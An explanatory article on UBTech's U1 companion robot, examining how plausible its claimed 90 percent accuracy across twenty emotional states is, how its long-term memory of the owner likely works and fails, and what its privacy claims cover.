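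People also read faces differently across cultures. For *Perceptions of Emotion from Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (2014), Maria Gendron and colleagues asked members of the Himba, a herding people in Namibia, to sort 36 photographs of faces by feeling. The Himba did not sort them as Ekman's theory predicts, and often described what the people were doing, such as laughing or looking. Unlike the Fore in Ekman's experiment, they were given no stories to match to the faces and no short list of answers. This suggests that part of the agreement Ekman found came from his method.

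In *Facial Expressions of Emotion Are Not Culturally Universal* (2012), a study more relevant to the U1's main market, Rachael Jack and colleagues had 15 Western and 15 East Asian observers label thousands of computer-generated facial movements. The researchers used the answers to reconstruct what each observer expected an emotion to look like. The Western observers had six clearly separate patterns. The East Asian observers' patterns overlapped more, especially for surprise, fear, disgust and anger, and relied more on the eyes to show how intense an emotion was. Software trained on Western faces could therefore rely on signs around the mouth that a Chinese owner does not give.

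Despite these differences, people from different cultures can still read each other's emotions. Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined 97 studies in *On the Universality and Cultural Specificity of Emotion Recognition* (2002) and found that people recognised emotions across cultures far better than chance, though they were about 9 percentage points more accurate with members of their own group.

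### Happiness, embarrassment, grievance and fatigue

Reports on the U1 name four of the states its emotional model can recognise: happiness, embarrassment, grievance and fatigue. They are a useful sample because psychologists treat them very differently in their lists of emotions.

| State | Ekman's six (1971) | Ekman's fifteen (1999) | Cowen and Keltner's 27 (2017) | Russell's 28 words (1980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
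| Happiness | Yes | As several emotions, including amusement and contentment | As several emotions, including joy and amusement | "Happy" |
| Embarrassment | No | Yes | "Awkwardness" is close | No |
| Grievance | No | No | No | No |
| Fatigue | No | No | No | "Tired" |

**Happiness** is on every list, but it can be hard to recognise from a smile, because people also smile to be polite, to calm someone down or to hide something. For *Are Smiles a Sign of Happiness?* (1995), José-Miguel Fernández-Dols and María-Angeles Ruiz-Belda watched film of gold medallists at the 1992 Olympics. The athletes were presumably happy throughout the medal ceremony, yet they smiled mainly while dealing with officials or the crowd. In *Sociality of Solitary Smiling* (1991), Alan Fridlund found that people smiled more at an amusing video when they watched it with a friend, or merely believed a friend was watching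 it elsewhere, although they did not report being happier.

How well the U1 recognizes happiness could therefore depend on whether its owner thinks of it as company or as an appliance. An owner who thinks of it as company may smile at it often, sometimes out of politeness, while one who thinks of it as an appliance may enjoy the evening with a blank face.

**Embarrassment** may have a more distinctive visible sign than most people would expect. Keltner (1995), in *Signs of Appeasement*, filmed people who had become embarrassed in the laboratory and found a typical sequence. They looked down, smiled while pressing their lips together as if to stop the smile, turned their heads away and sometimes touched their faces. The display took about five seconds. A program that examined only one frame could easily mistake the smile for happiness, so the emotional model would have to follow the movement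 over time.

Embarrassment also usually needs an audience. In *The Influence of Robot Anthropomorphism on the Feelings of Embarrassment When Interacting with Robots* (2010), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that people undergoing a mock medical examination were less embarrassed in front of a plain technical box than in front of a robot. UBTech has made the U1 look as human as it can, so users may feel more embarrassment for its software to recognise.

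**Grievance** is the usual English translation of the Chinese word *weiqu* (委屈), but it doesn't fit well, because an English grievance can be a formal complaint to an employer. *Weiqu* is the hurt of someone who has been treated unfairly, or whose effort nobody has noticed, and who has had to keep quiet about it. A child feels it when a parent scolds them for something a sibling did. "Hard done by" comes close in British English, though it sounds more like self-pity. *Weiqu* can also be a verb, which a host can use to apologise for putting a guest up on the sofa.

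*Weiqu* often looks like sadness, with lowered eyes, a tight voice and perhaps tears. But sadness requires only a loss, while *weiqu* requires an injustice, usually at the hands of someone whose good opinion matters, and a protest that the person has held back. If the person did protest, most observers would call the emotion anger. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth found this kind of difference in *Patterns of Cognitive Appraisal in Emotion* (1985), where people recalled times when they had felt each of 15 emotions. The emotions differed in how people judged the situation, including who was responsible for it and how certain they were about it, and a camera cannot see those judgements.

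The difference affects how the robot should reply. A sad person may want company or distraction, while someone who feels *weiqu* usually wants to hear that the blame was unfair. The robot has only the owner's side of the story, so it would have to acknowledge the feeling without knowing whether the complaint is justified.

**Fatigue** is probably not an emotion. Emotions are normally about something, such as a dog that frightens someone or a remark that embarrasses them, but tiredness after four hours of sleep isn't about anything. Neither of Ekman's lists includes fatigue. Psychologists do count it as a mood or as a feeling in a broader sense, which is why Russell's circle includes "tired". The Profile of Mood States, a 1971 questionnaire that clinics and sports researchers still use, has a separate scale for fatigue.

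UBTech's English phrase, "emotional states", is loose enough to cover fatigue, and a companion ought to notice when its owner is exhausted. But if fatigue counts, sleepiness, calm, concentration and boredom could too, which makes it much easier to reach twenty. Some of these would also be easier to detect than real emotions. Tired people yawn, blink slowly and let their eyelids droop whether or not anyone is watching, and carmakers already sell cameras that look for these signs in drivers. Fatigue may well be the state that the U1 recognises best, while *weiqu* is likely to be one of the hardest.

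### What words and memory add

Most of what people know about each other's feelings comes from conversation. Judith Hall and Marianne Schmid Mast tested this in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (2007) by asking people to guess what someone in a recorded conversation had been thinking and feeling from the full video, the audio alone, a transcript or the silent video. The words contributed most to accuracy, followed by tone of voice and then the picture. A robot with a good language model could therefore recognize feelings reasonably well even with poor computer vision.

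Pictures still help with some emotions. Zhou and colleagues' AI models did better on compound emotions when they were given pictures of the speakers. The pictures made no significant difference to how well the models reasoned about emotions, for which the dialogue seems to have been enough.

Words can also mislead, because people do not always say what they feel. NYU Steinhardt reports that Kang is also sceptical of programs that judge feelings from words alone, including the one in Moxie, a toy robot for children that tracks facial expressions and word choices. Tone and expression are most useful when they contradict the words, as with a flat "great, thanks" after bad news. If they show that something is wrong, the robot can ask about it without first identifying which of twenty emotions the person feels.

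The surrounding scene matters as well. In *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions* (2012), Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Viewers could tell the winners from the losers by their bodies, but not by their faces alone. When the researchers put a winner's face on a loser's body, viewers believed they saw misery in the face.

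Knowledge of a person's past helps in a similar way. Linda Stinson and William Ickes compared pairs of male friends with pairs of male strangers in *Empathic Accuracy in the Interactions of Male Friends Versus Male Strangers* (1992). The friends were about 50 percent better at inferring each other's thoughts and feelings. Much of this advantage came from what they knew about each other's lives, which let them follow references to events outside the conversation. This finding is the best argument for giving a companion robot a memory of its user's life.

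Suppose the owner of a U1 comes home late, sits down and says little. Her face and voice suggest something unpleasant and low in energy, which could be sadness, fatigue, disappointment or *weiqu*. She then says that she stayed until ten to correct a colleague's report and that the manager thanked the colleague. Her account describes an injustice that she did not protest, so *weiqu* is the best guess. If the robot's memory also shows that the same thing happened two weeks ago, that guess is more secure, and the robot can give a better reply than "You look sad." The system has then told four similar states apart, but mostly by interpreting her account of what happened.

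Memory can also lead the robot to misjudge why its owner is quiet. After several such evenings, it may attribute her silence to trouble at work even when the cause is her father's illness. Friends make this mistake too, but they usually have other sources of news, while the U1 depends largely on what its owner chooses to tell it and what it sees and hears at home.

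## What would 90 percent accuracy mean?

UBTech's figure could describe a program that reads emotions very well or one that recognises little beyond "neutral" and "happy", depending on the test, especially how often each state came up. In published tests from 2025 and 2026, leading systems scored between about 39 and 76 percent on sets of six to 26 emotions. Ninety percent on twenty states would be exceptional if the system were tested on strangers talking naturally at home, though a company could honestly reach that score with easier material.

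### Accuracy, recall and precision

To test a system of this kind, engineers collect recordings or sentences and give each one a label, the emotion they regard as the right answer. They then run the system and compare its answers with the labels. Accuracy covers the whole test:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all items

Recall and precision each concern a single emotion. Recall is the share of the real cases that the system finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are right. For grievance, the formulas are:

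recall = correct reports of grievance ÷ all real cases of grievance

precision = correct reports of grievance ÷ all reports of grievance

A robot with low recall overlooks its owner's hurt, while one with low precision consoles people who are fine. It is easy to improve one at the expense of the other. A robot that reported grievance all day would have perfect recall and terrible precision. Researchers therefore often combine the two in a single score:

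F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is closer to the lower of precision and recall. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each emotion, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 gives common emotions more influence.

The "accuracy rate" in UBTECH's release presumably means accuracy in the sense above, but it might mean precision, because people mix up the similar Chinese terms for accuracy (准确率) and precision (精确率).

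### How 90 percent can hide the difficult states

In the first of two invented examples, a system is tested on 100 moments from a user's day. She is neutral in 70 and happy in 15. The other 15 moments fall among 18 further states, such as embarrassment, grievance and fatigue. The system gets every neutral and happy moment right, plus 5 of the remaining 15. Its accuracy is 90 percent, because 70 + 15 + 5 = 90.

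Yet the system has found only a third of the moments that require a fine-grained model. A program with just two labels, neutral and happy, could have scored 85 percent on the same test. Fifteen moments also cannot cover 18 states, so the test contains no information about at least three of them. If each of the 15 moments showed a different state, the average recall over the 17 states that occurred would be 7 out of 17, or 41 percent.

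This problem disappears if every state is equally common in the test, because accuracy then equals average recall. But emotions are not equally common in real life, and it is hard to even them out in a dataset. When Demszky and colleagues collected Reddit comments for GoEmotions, they left out forums where more than 30 percent of the comments were neutral. Neutral still made up 26 percent of the labels, and admiration was 30 times as frequent as grief. An owner at home in the evening is probably neutral far more often than people commenting on Reddit.

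### False alarms

In the second example, grievance is a rare state that occurs in 10 of 1,000 moments. The system finds 9 of them, so its recall is 90 percent. It also misreads 10 percent of the other 990 moments, or 99, and reports grievance in a third of those. That adds 33 false alarms to the 9 correct reports, so only about 21 percent of its 42 reports of grievance are right.

Overall accuracy in this example is again exactly 90 percent. But when the robot told its owner that someone had treated her unfairly, it would be wrong nearly four times as often as it was right.

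Precision depends heavily on the share of errors that are false reports of grievance. If the 99 errors were spread evenly over the 19 possible wrong labels, only about five would be false reports of grievance, and precision would be 63 percent. But errors tend to cluster among similar states, and a tired or disappointed face can easily be mistaken for an aggrieved one.

Much of the low precision comes from grievance being rare. In a balanced test of 1,000 moments and twenty states, grievance would occur 50 times. With the same error rates, the system would find 45 cases and raise about 32 false alarms, so its precision would be 59 percent instead of 21 percent. A balanced test is therefore good for measuring recall but overstates precision, at least for states that are rare at home.

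For example, the model that Demszky and colleagues trained on the GoEmotions dataset found 63 percent of the comments that expressed annoyance, but it was right only 24 percent of the time when it labeled a comment as annoyed.

### What else can change the score

**The list of states** affects how hard the task is, because similar states are easy to confuse. When Demszky and colleagues merged their 27 emotions into six broad groups, the average F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.64. It reached 0.69 when they used only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. A company that tested twenty states could therefore report a much better figure if it accepted any state from the right group than if it required the exact one.

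What counts as a correct answer depends on where the labels came from. If an actor was told to act embarrassed, the system has to match that instruction. If annotators labeled the clip, it has to match how the person looked to them. Only a label from the person in the recording comes close to what that person felt.

The labels also depend on who assigns them. In the latest round of a yearly emotion recognition competition, described in *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the organisers had candidates label 12 trial clips and dropped anyone who differed too much from the majority. The remaining annotators then decided each label by majority vote. This is a reasonable way to get consistent labels, but it also removes people who read faces differently.

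Test designers can also remove disputed clips. In another part of the same competition, three annotators chose the better of two descriptions of a person's emotion. They agreed on only 380 of 1,000 clips, and the organisers discarded the rest. A test of twenty states that kept only unanimous cases would leave out many of the moments that are hardest for a companion robot.

**Acted emotion** is usually clearer than natural emotion, but it is easy mainly for systems that have trained on similar performances. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 AI models on recordings of actors in a laboratory and on clips from less controlled settings. The highest score was 32.6 percent on the laboratory clips and 52.8 percent, from a different model, on the others. The researchers suspect that most of the models had trained on material like the less controlled clips.

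**The number of labels per item** matters because people can be embarrassed and amused at once. If a clip has two labels, a tester has to decide whether one correct answer is enough. A test may also allow the model several guesses. *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026) describes a common measure called the hit rate, which counts an answer as correct if the recorded emotion is among those the model named. A program that named three of twenty states at random would score 15 percent on this measure, compared with 5 percent if it named only one.

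An even more lenient method is to ask a yes-or-no question about each state, such as "Is she embarrassed?" or "Is she tired?" If there were twenty equally common states and each moment had only one label, a program that always answered "no" would be right 95 percent of the time, which would count as "over 90 percent accuracy" even though it never recognised any of the states.

**Familiar speakers** also make a test easier. Some people sound angry when they are only in a hurry, and a system trained on a person's recordings can learn such habits. If engineers shuffle all their clips and set some aside for testing, the same people will usually appear in both the training and test sets, so the result measures how well the system reads speakers it was trained on. A new U1 won't have been trained on its owner's recordings, so the most relevant test would use only people who were absent from training.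 A second test, after those people had used the robot for some weeks, could show how much it had learned about them.

### Results from text

GoEmotions is old, but it has about as many categories as UBTech claims. In 2020, Demszky and colleagues' best model had an average F1 of 0.46 over the 27 emotions and neutral. It did best on gratitude, at 0.86, because people tend to express it with the word "thanks". It scored zero on grief, which was rare in the data and which it tended to confuse with sadness. *Emo Pillars* (2025) reported an F1 of 0.55 on the same comments. That is a modest gain given how much language models improved in those five years, and part of the reason may be that human readers disagreed about many of the labels.

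F1 and accuracy are different measures, so an F1 score of 0.55 does not mean 55 percent accuracy. The pattern across emotions is more useful because it shows that a model can do very well on emotions people put into words and still fail on those they leave unspoken.

### Results from video and sound

Newer tests mostly use short videos, which are closer to what the U1 sees and hears. The fine-grained part of MME-Emotion, from August 2025, is the closest match to UBTech's claim. According to *OmniOPSD* (2026), it consists of 500 clips from BoLD, a collection of body language in films that has 26 emotion categories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 38.6 percent. Even that overstates its accuracy, because the score is the share of recorded emotions that the model named, with no penalty for wrong extra guesses.

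Tests from late 2026 cover newer models but fewer emotions. *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called MIME, which includes seven emotions in nearly equal numbers. On clips with picture and sound intact, the best of seven models, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0, was right 51.13 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for guessing.

Across the whole test, which also included damaged clips, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash found 68 percent of the neutral moments but only 21 percent of the disgusted ones. Its F1 for neutral was 0.41, which implies that only about 30 percent of its "neutral" answers were right. The model seems to have answered "neutral" when the signs were unclear. That habit hurts its score on a balanced test, but it would raise accuracy in a home where most moments are neutral.

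*From Surface to Depth* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026) reported better results on a test with eight emotions. The paper's own model, CogEmo-MoE, reached 71.43 percent accuracy. The best general-purpose model, Qwen3-Omni, reached 63.10 percent, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 59.13 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51.59 percent, but it was tested without sound.

This is encouraging for UBTech. CogEmo-MoE is built around a language model with only 1.8 billion parameters, so a small model with the right training can beat much larger ones, and a chip inside a robot could plausibly run it. However, the researchers drew its training clips from the same collection as the test clips, which usually raises accuracy. The model's macro-F1 was 57.17 percent, 14 points below its accuracy, so it did noticeably worse on some emotions than the overall figure suggests.

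### When the person is listening

One test in MER 2026 is especially relevant to a talking robot. Contestants received 9,395 clips of people speaking, labeled with the speakers' emotions. They then had to choose one of six emotion labels for the person listening in each of 574 new clips. The voice and words in those clips belonged to the other person, so the listener's face and movements were the only direct evidence.

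Lian and colleagues built several simple systems for comparison. One that combined sound, words and pictures was right 82 percent of the time on speakers but only 56 percent on listeners. Their best system for listeners used pictures alone and reached about 61 percent. *From Expression to Reaction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that took second place in the competition, with a weighted F1 of 76.25 percent. It used the other person's words only to decide between two likely readings of the listener's face.

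The owner of a U1 will spend much of each conversation listening to the robot. If UBTech tested the emotional model only on people who were speaking, the model could be much less accurate while the owner is listening, which is also when the robot would need to detect a bad reaction to what it said.

### Tests without a fixed list

Some researchers let the model describe emotions in its own words. In the fine-grained part of MER 2026, the organisers' best comparison system scored 60.27 percent. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) tested 16 models on a similar task. GPT-5.4 came first, with 57.73 percent for emotions that people in the videos expressed.

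In these results, choosing words freely appears no harder than picking from a list of seven emotions, largely because of the scoring. Both tests use emotion wheels, diagrams with a few basic emotions in the centre and narrower ones around them. In MER 2026, the scoring program replaces each narrow term with the basic emotion at the centre before it compares the answers. If a wheel places "annoyed" and "furious" under anger, a model that confuses them loses no points. Gao and colleagues added a second measure that accounts for the size of an error, and GPT-5.4 scored 48.89 percent on it.

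The table collects the main results. The scores come from different clips and measures, so they do not form a ranking.

| Test | Date | Emotions | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments, Demszky and colleagues | 2020 | 27 and neutral | F1 of 0.46, later 0.55 in *Emo Pillars* |
| Film clips, Zhang and colleagues | August 2025 | 26 | 38.6% of recorded emotions named |
| Free choice of words, Lian and colleagues | April 2026 | No fixed list | 60.27% F-score, organisers' system |
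| Free choice of words, Gao and colleagues | August 2026 | No fixed list | 57.73% F-score |
| Listeners, Wang and colleagues | October 2026 | 6 | 76.25% weighted F1, second place |
| Video with sound, Li and colleagues | October 2026 | 8 | 71.43% accuracy |
| Video with sound, Jia and colleagues | November 2026 | 7 | 51.13% accuracy |

None of these tests includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5, and several models in the latest tests are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families, so the best systems of December 2026 may well do better. The clips are also short, and the models have no earlier information about the people in them. A robot with months of information about its owner could score higher.

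### When would 90 percent be plausible?

The easiest way to reach 90 percent would be to test the model on written sentences. UBTech could ask a language model to write sentences such as "I stayed until ten to fix his report and he got all the credit", fifty for each of twenty emotional states, and then have the emotional model sort them by state. Sentences written to express one emotion usually make it obvious, so a good language model could plausibly sort more than 90 percent of them correctly.

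A system could reach the same figure on recordings if a small group of actors performed each state on cue and the same actors appeared in both training and testing. Discarding every clip that annotators disagreed about would also raise the score, as would counting a response as correct if any of the model's first three guesses was right. As the first example showed, a system can reach 90 percent on a test of mostly neutral and happy moments even if it misses most of the others.

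None of this would be dishonest if UBTech described it. Engineers often start with easy material because a system that fails there will also fail in a living room.

The figure would be exceptional in a test closer to the product's real use. People new to the system would talk naturally, in ordinary light and with a television on, and the system would have to choose which of twenty equally common states matched what they said they felt. The closest published result is the 51 percent that general models scored on seven emotions in MIME. Specialised training put CogEmo-MoE about 8 points ahead of the best general model, and Wang and colleagues beat the organisers' best system by about 17. Adding the larger gain to the MIME result would give only 68 percent, with about a third as many states. This calculation is rough because it combines different tests, but the gap to 90 percent is large.

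If UBTech's figure comes from a real test, the test was probably one of the easier kinds. A system that read twenty states in strangers with 90 percent accuracy would be so far ahead of the published results that UBTech would have a strong commercial reason to demonstrate it. A secret advance is still possible, since companies do not publish everything they can do.

### A test report that an outsider could check

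A report of a few pages from UBTech would be enough, without the model or any recordings of its customers, if it contained the following.

| Item | What UBTech would need to publish |
|---|---|
| System | The software version, whether it ran in the robot or on a server, and whether it used the face, voice, words, touch or stored memories |
| States | The full list in Chinese, with a definition and an example of each, and whether "neutral" is one of them |
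| Material | The number of items for each state, where they came from, and whether the people were acting |
| People | Their number, ages and dialects, and confirmation that none of them appeared in the training data |
| Labels | Who chose them, how often the annotators agreed, and how many items UBTech discarded |
| Scoring | How many answers the system could give, what counted as correct, and what happened when it gave no answer |
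| Results | A table of every recorded state against every answer |
| Comparisons | The scores of a program that always answers "neutral", a general-purpose AI model and a human who did not help with the labels |

The most valuable item is the confusion matrix, a table of results with a row for each recorded state and a column for each answer. Each cell gives the number of times that combination occurred. Anyone could use the table to calculate the accuracy and the recall and precision for each state, and to estimate how many false alarms to expect in a home where grievance is much rarer than in the test.

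The test would have to be fairly large. If the system found 9 out of 10 cases of grievance, its true recall could be anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent, because the sample is so small. To measure a recall of 90 percent to within about five points, UBTech would need roughly 140 cases of each state, or 2,800 for twenty states. That is less than half the number of clips in MME-Emotion, so a company that plans to deliver 10,000 robots in a year could easily run a test of this size.

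An outside laboratory should also choose the test material and keep it from UBTech until the software is final. In MER 2026, contestants similarly had to label a longer list of clips without knowing which ones would be scored. For the U1, the laboratory could recruit several dozen new owners and ask them at random moments over a few weeks what they were feeling, without showing them the robot's answer first. Comparing their answers with the robot's would show how often it was right at home, including during long neutral evenings, in bad lighting and during arguments with the television on.

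## What does the U1 remember, and where is it kept?

UBTech says the U1 builds a record of its owner over its lifetime and stores it encrypted inside the robot. Software of this kind usually saves short notes about past conversations and searches them before each reply. It handles fixed facts fairly well but often fails when the owner's life changes. The notes would easily fit inside the robot, but the robot almost certainly has to send some of them to a server whenever the larger model answers.

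### A companion that the owner raises

According to KrASIA, Agent Memory OS lets the robot record and respond to changes in the user's condition "throughout the product lifecycle". Heyupnow says the record includes a map of the home, a timeline, and the owner's relationships and preferences, but UBTech's press release does not list its contents.

In China, UBTech sells the model as 养成系 ("cultivation type"), a term from games in which the player raises a character over time. The online shop promises that the robot will understand its owner better the more they talk, as 谢 (2026) reports in *优必选超仿生机器人亮相，预售订单破万台*. Chen Songqing, who runs a technology company in Guangzhou, says in 每日经济新闻's *机器人伴侣来了！10天预售3800台 搭载养成系情感大模型* (2026) that an ordinary language model starts every conversation afresh, while this one keeps a "personality file" of the user's preferences and emotional patterns. He compares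 it to a search system that runs continuously, with an added emotional feedback loop. Chen is an outsider making an informed guess, but his description matches how most such products work.

The robot's personality could adapt in the same way. If the file records that the owner dislikes jokes when she is tired, the same model will behave differently with her than with someone else. UBTech could also train a small add-on to the model for each customer, but that would cost more and make mistakes harder to find and remove.

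Heyupnow reports that a digital version of the U1 is available in the phone app from 15 July, and that its memories transfer to the physical robot on delivery. In September, 杨 mentioned reports that deliveries of the Pro had slipped to 30 November, but UBTech called those reports inaccurate. A customer who did wait that long could have had four and a half months of conversations in the app, and any misunderstandings stored in that time would also transfer to the robot.

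### How a language model remembers

Once developers have trained a language model, its parameters normally stay fixed. After that, its only information about a user is what appears in the prompt, the text it receives before each reply. Putting every past conversation into the prompt would be the simplest form of memory, but two hours of talk a day at 150 words a minute comes to about 6.6 million words a year, far more than most models can process at once.

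Long prompts can also make answers worse. In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o questions about a user's past. It answered 87 percent correctly when given only the relevant conversations, but 61 percent when given the whole history of about 50 conversations. GPT-4o is long out of date, but short prompts are still cheaper and faster. Most systems therefore keep a separate memory and work in four steps.

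**Extraction.** A language model reads the conversation and writes notes such as "Father in hospital with pneumonia". Some systems keep the original exchange instead. Wu and colleagues found that replacing conversations with extracted facts generally made answers worse because details were lost, but it improved answers to questions that drew on several conversations.

**Storage.** The system saves each note with a date. It usually also saves an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning, so notes about similar things have similar numbers. A year of conversation in plain text takes up about 40 megabytes, so the U1 could easily hold it. Video of the same conversations would need hundreds of gigabytes.

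**Search.** When the owner says something, the system turns her remark into an embedding too and looks for the closest notes. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The system puts the best few notes from its search into the prompt, along with instructions about the robot's personality, the last few minutes of conversation and the new remark. The model writes a reply from this prompt and has no other access to the memory, so a note that the search misses can't affect the reply.

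### A father who falls ill and recovers

Suppose that on 3 March a U1 owner says her father is in hospital with pneumonia and she visits him every evening. On 20 April she mentions that Dad is back at his morning tai chi and has beaten her at cards. On 10 May she says she is spending the weekend with her father. A good companion would ask whether she is looking forward to it instead of telling her how worried she must be.

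She has never said that her father recovered. In April the system has to infer that he did, connect "Dad" with the man in hospital, and change the status of the March note, and it can go wrong at each step.

| Step | Possible failure | Result in May |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction in March | The system saves "visits hospital every evening" without the reason | The robot thinks she works there or is ill herself |
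| Extraction in April | The system treats the card game as small talk and saves nothing | The father is still ill, as far as the robot knows |
| Updating | The system saves the April note but leaves the March note marked as current | The memory holds two conflicting accounts |
| Search | The word "father" matches the March note better than the April one | The model sees only the illness |
| Reading | The model receives both notes and relies on the older one | The robot offers sympathy although it has the right information |

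Dates can help with the search. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, describes a common formula that gives newer notes a bonus:

score = similarity + λ × d^age

Here λ sets how much newness counts, and d is a number a little below 1 that makes the bonus shrink with age. If the May remark in the example has a similarity of 0.80 to the March note and 0.75 to the April note, similarity alone would put the illness first. With λ = 0.2, d = 0.98 and age in days, the March note scores 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85 and the April note scores 0.75 + 0.13 = 0.88, so the recovery comes first.

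It is better to mark the March note as past than to delete it. Deleting it would also prevent the mistake, but the robot would then have no record to explain why she is frightened when her father starts coughing the next winter. The state may also change again. In an example from Chen, Niu and colleagues' *HaluMem* (2025), a user's health improves to "Good" and later worsens to "Poor", and the system has to follow both changes.

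### Tests of long-term memory

LongMemEval, a test by Wu and colleagues, has 500 questions about long chat histories. It covers five abilities: recalling a detail, combining several conversations, reasoning about time, noticing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the user never gave the information. Many facts come up indirectly, as when a user asking about car insurance mentions that the car is new.

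In August 2024, the researchers tried 97 of the LongMemEval questions on ChatGPT with much shorter histories. It got 58 percent right, while the same model got 92 percent when it could read the whole history. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the conversations went on. Scores have risen since then, and *Beyond Recall* (2026) puts published results for memory systems at 68 to 85 percent. It also notes that every answer in LongMemEval was explicitly stated by someone in the conversations. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports that questions about changed facts and about time best separate good systems from weak ones.

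The father's recovery is closer to the cases in *STALE*, by Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026). In one example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't contradict the first, but an assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The test has 400 such cases and asks about each in three ways. Some changes concern the same fact, such as a new address, while others affect a different fact, as the broken leg does.

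The table gives the share of correct responses for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model in the test, and CUPMEM, an experimental memory system the researchers built.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on | CUPMEM, same fact | CUPMEM, knock-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Does the user still cycle to work?" | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| With a false assumption: "Since the user cycles daily, plan the bike's maintenance" | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
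| Ordinary request: "Suggest a commute for this week" | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Overall, Gemini scored 55.2 percent and CUPMEM scored 68.0 percent. CUPMEM used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model that scored only 8.7 percent by itself. CUPMEM checks old notes for conflicts when new information arrives, rather than when it replies, so better handling of updates can make up for a weak model. But it did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, which are most of what a companion gets. Newer models are now available and may well do better.

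Five existing memory systems scored between 5 and 18 percent with the same small model. Chao and colleagues examined the best of them, LightMem. When new information came in, its search found the outdated note in about 60 percent of cases, but the system marked only 3.3 percent of those notes as needing an update, so most failures came after the search had succeeded.

Murshed's test, from November 2026, measures only the search step. It has 468 questions about the current state of real facts that changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. Searching by similarity alone put an outdated fact first 53 percent of the time and the current one first 46 percent. Choosing the newer of the two best matches raised the share of current facts to 92.5 percent. A system that always recognised two statements as versions of the same fact, and overwrote the older one, reached 97.9 percent.

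Those are good results, but the statements repeated each person's full name. When later statements used a short form, such as a surname alone, a typical system that overwrites notes when they look similar enough fell from 86 to 51 percent. People talk much more loosely at home. An owner might call their father "Dad", "the old man" or just "he", and might call their father-in-law "Dad" too.

Murshed also found that outdated notes reduce accuracy even when the right note comes first. Two systems returned the same top result for every question, but the accuracy of the final answers differed by 29.5 points with one language model and by 65.6 points with another. The weaker system also returned outdated facts lower in its results, and the models could not see any dates. A robot that keeps old notes should therefore at least show the model the date of each one.

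Other recent tests cover more of the memory process. HaluMem checks extraction, updating and answering separately, using about 15,000 individual memories, and finds that early errors build up and carry through to the answers. *MemOps* (2026) records what triggered each change in memory and which evidence supports it. The memory system in *Stashbird* (2026) has to handle conversations among several people, which a robot also hears when its owner has family to stay.

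UBTech has not published a score for Agent Memory OS on any of these tests. They all use text, so the company could run them on the memory system without a robot.

### A history of moods

A record of past emotions could help the emotional model learn its owner's habits. It could also reveal patterns that no single conversation would, such as the owner feeling low every Sunday evening for two months.

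But unlike the note about the hospital, these entries are things the robot inferred rather than things someone said, and it will sometimes be wrong. In the earlier example of a system with 90 percent accuracy, 33 of its 42 reports of grievance were false. If the robot saved all 42, its record of the person would contain nearly five times as many grievances as it had correctly detected.

A misreading can then reinforce itself. For example, a simple hypothetical robot might have to decide whether its owner is showing fatigue or grievance on evenings when her face and voice fit both equally well. It starts with one point for each and adds a point to whichever it chooses. If it happens to choose grievance on the first evening, it rates grievance twice as likely as fatigue on the second. If it chooses grievance every evening, the score after ten evenings is 11 to 1 and it rates grievance 92 percent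 likely, although it has no new evidence about her.

The owner's corrections may not help if the system mishandles them. In another HaluMem example, an assistant says the user's friends Linda and Mark supported her. She replies that it was Linda and Joseph, but the memory system still records Mark's name. A guess about the owner's emotions is even harder to correct, because the robot may never say it aloud.

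Stored facts can also affect how a model reads emotions. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models the same emotional scenarios with different user profiles. The models' interpretations varied with the profile, and several of the stronger models were more accurate for users from advantaged backgrounds. A long memory can therefore bias a robot's judgement even if every fact in it is true.

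Designers can limit the damage by saving the observation separately from the interpretation. An entry that reads "Short answers, looked down, possibly grievance, she did not confirm it" instead of "felt aggrieved" leaves room for a later correction. UBTech has not said which kind of entry the U1 keeps.

### Three layers of privacy

UBTech's press release describes a privacy design with three layers: "local-first processing, minimal cloud dependency, and user-controlled hardware safeguards". Local-first processing means the robot does what it can on its own processors, and minimal cloud dependency limits what it sends to servers. The company does not explain the hardware safeguards, but the usual examples are a camera shutter and a switch that cuts off the microphones.

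Other accounts make the second layer stricter. TechNode (2026) reports that the robot encrypts and stores interaction data locally by default, with no mandatory uploads. The strongest version is in a press release, Kyodo News PR Wire's *China's UBTECH unveils full-sized ultra-bionic humanoid robot U1 series*, which says that "all data is locally encrypted and stored end-to-end". (The same release calls the emotional model Resonance-LM, which supports the name in humanoid.guide's catalogue.)

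Most of these statements are about storage, but a robot can store everything locally and still send much of it out. If the slow half of the U1's "brain" runs on a server, as its size suggests, the robot has to send the prompt there. When the owner asks for advice about her father, the prompt has to include the notes about his pneumonia for the model to use them. Encryption protects the notes on the way, but the server normally has to decrypt them before the model can process them. Her privacy then depends on how long the server keeps the text and who can see it, which UBTech has not disclosed.

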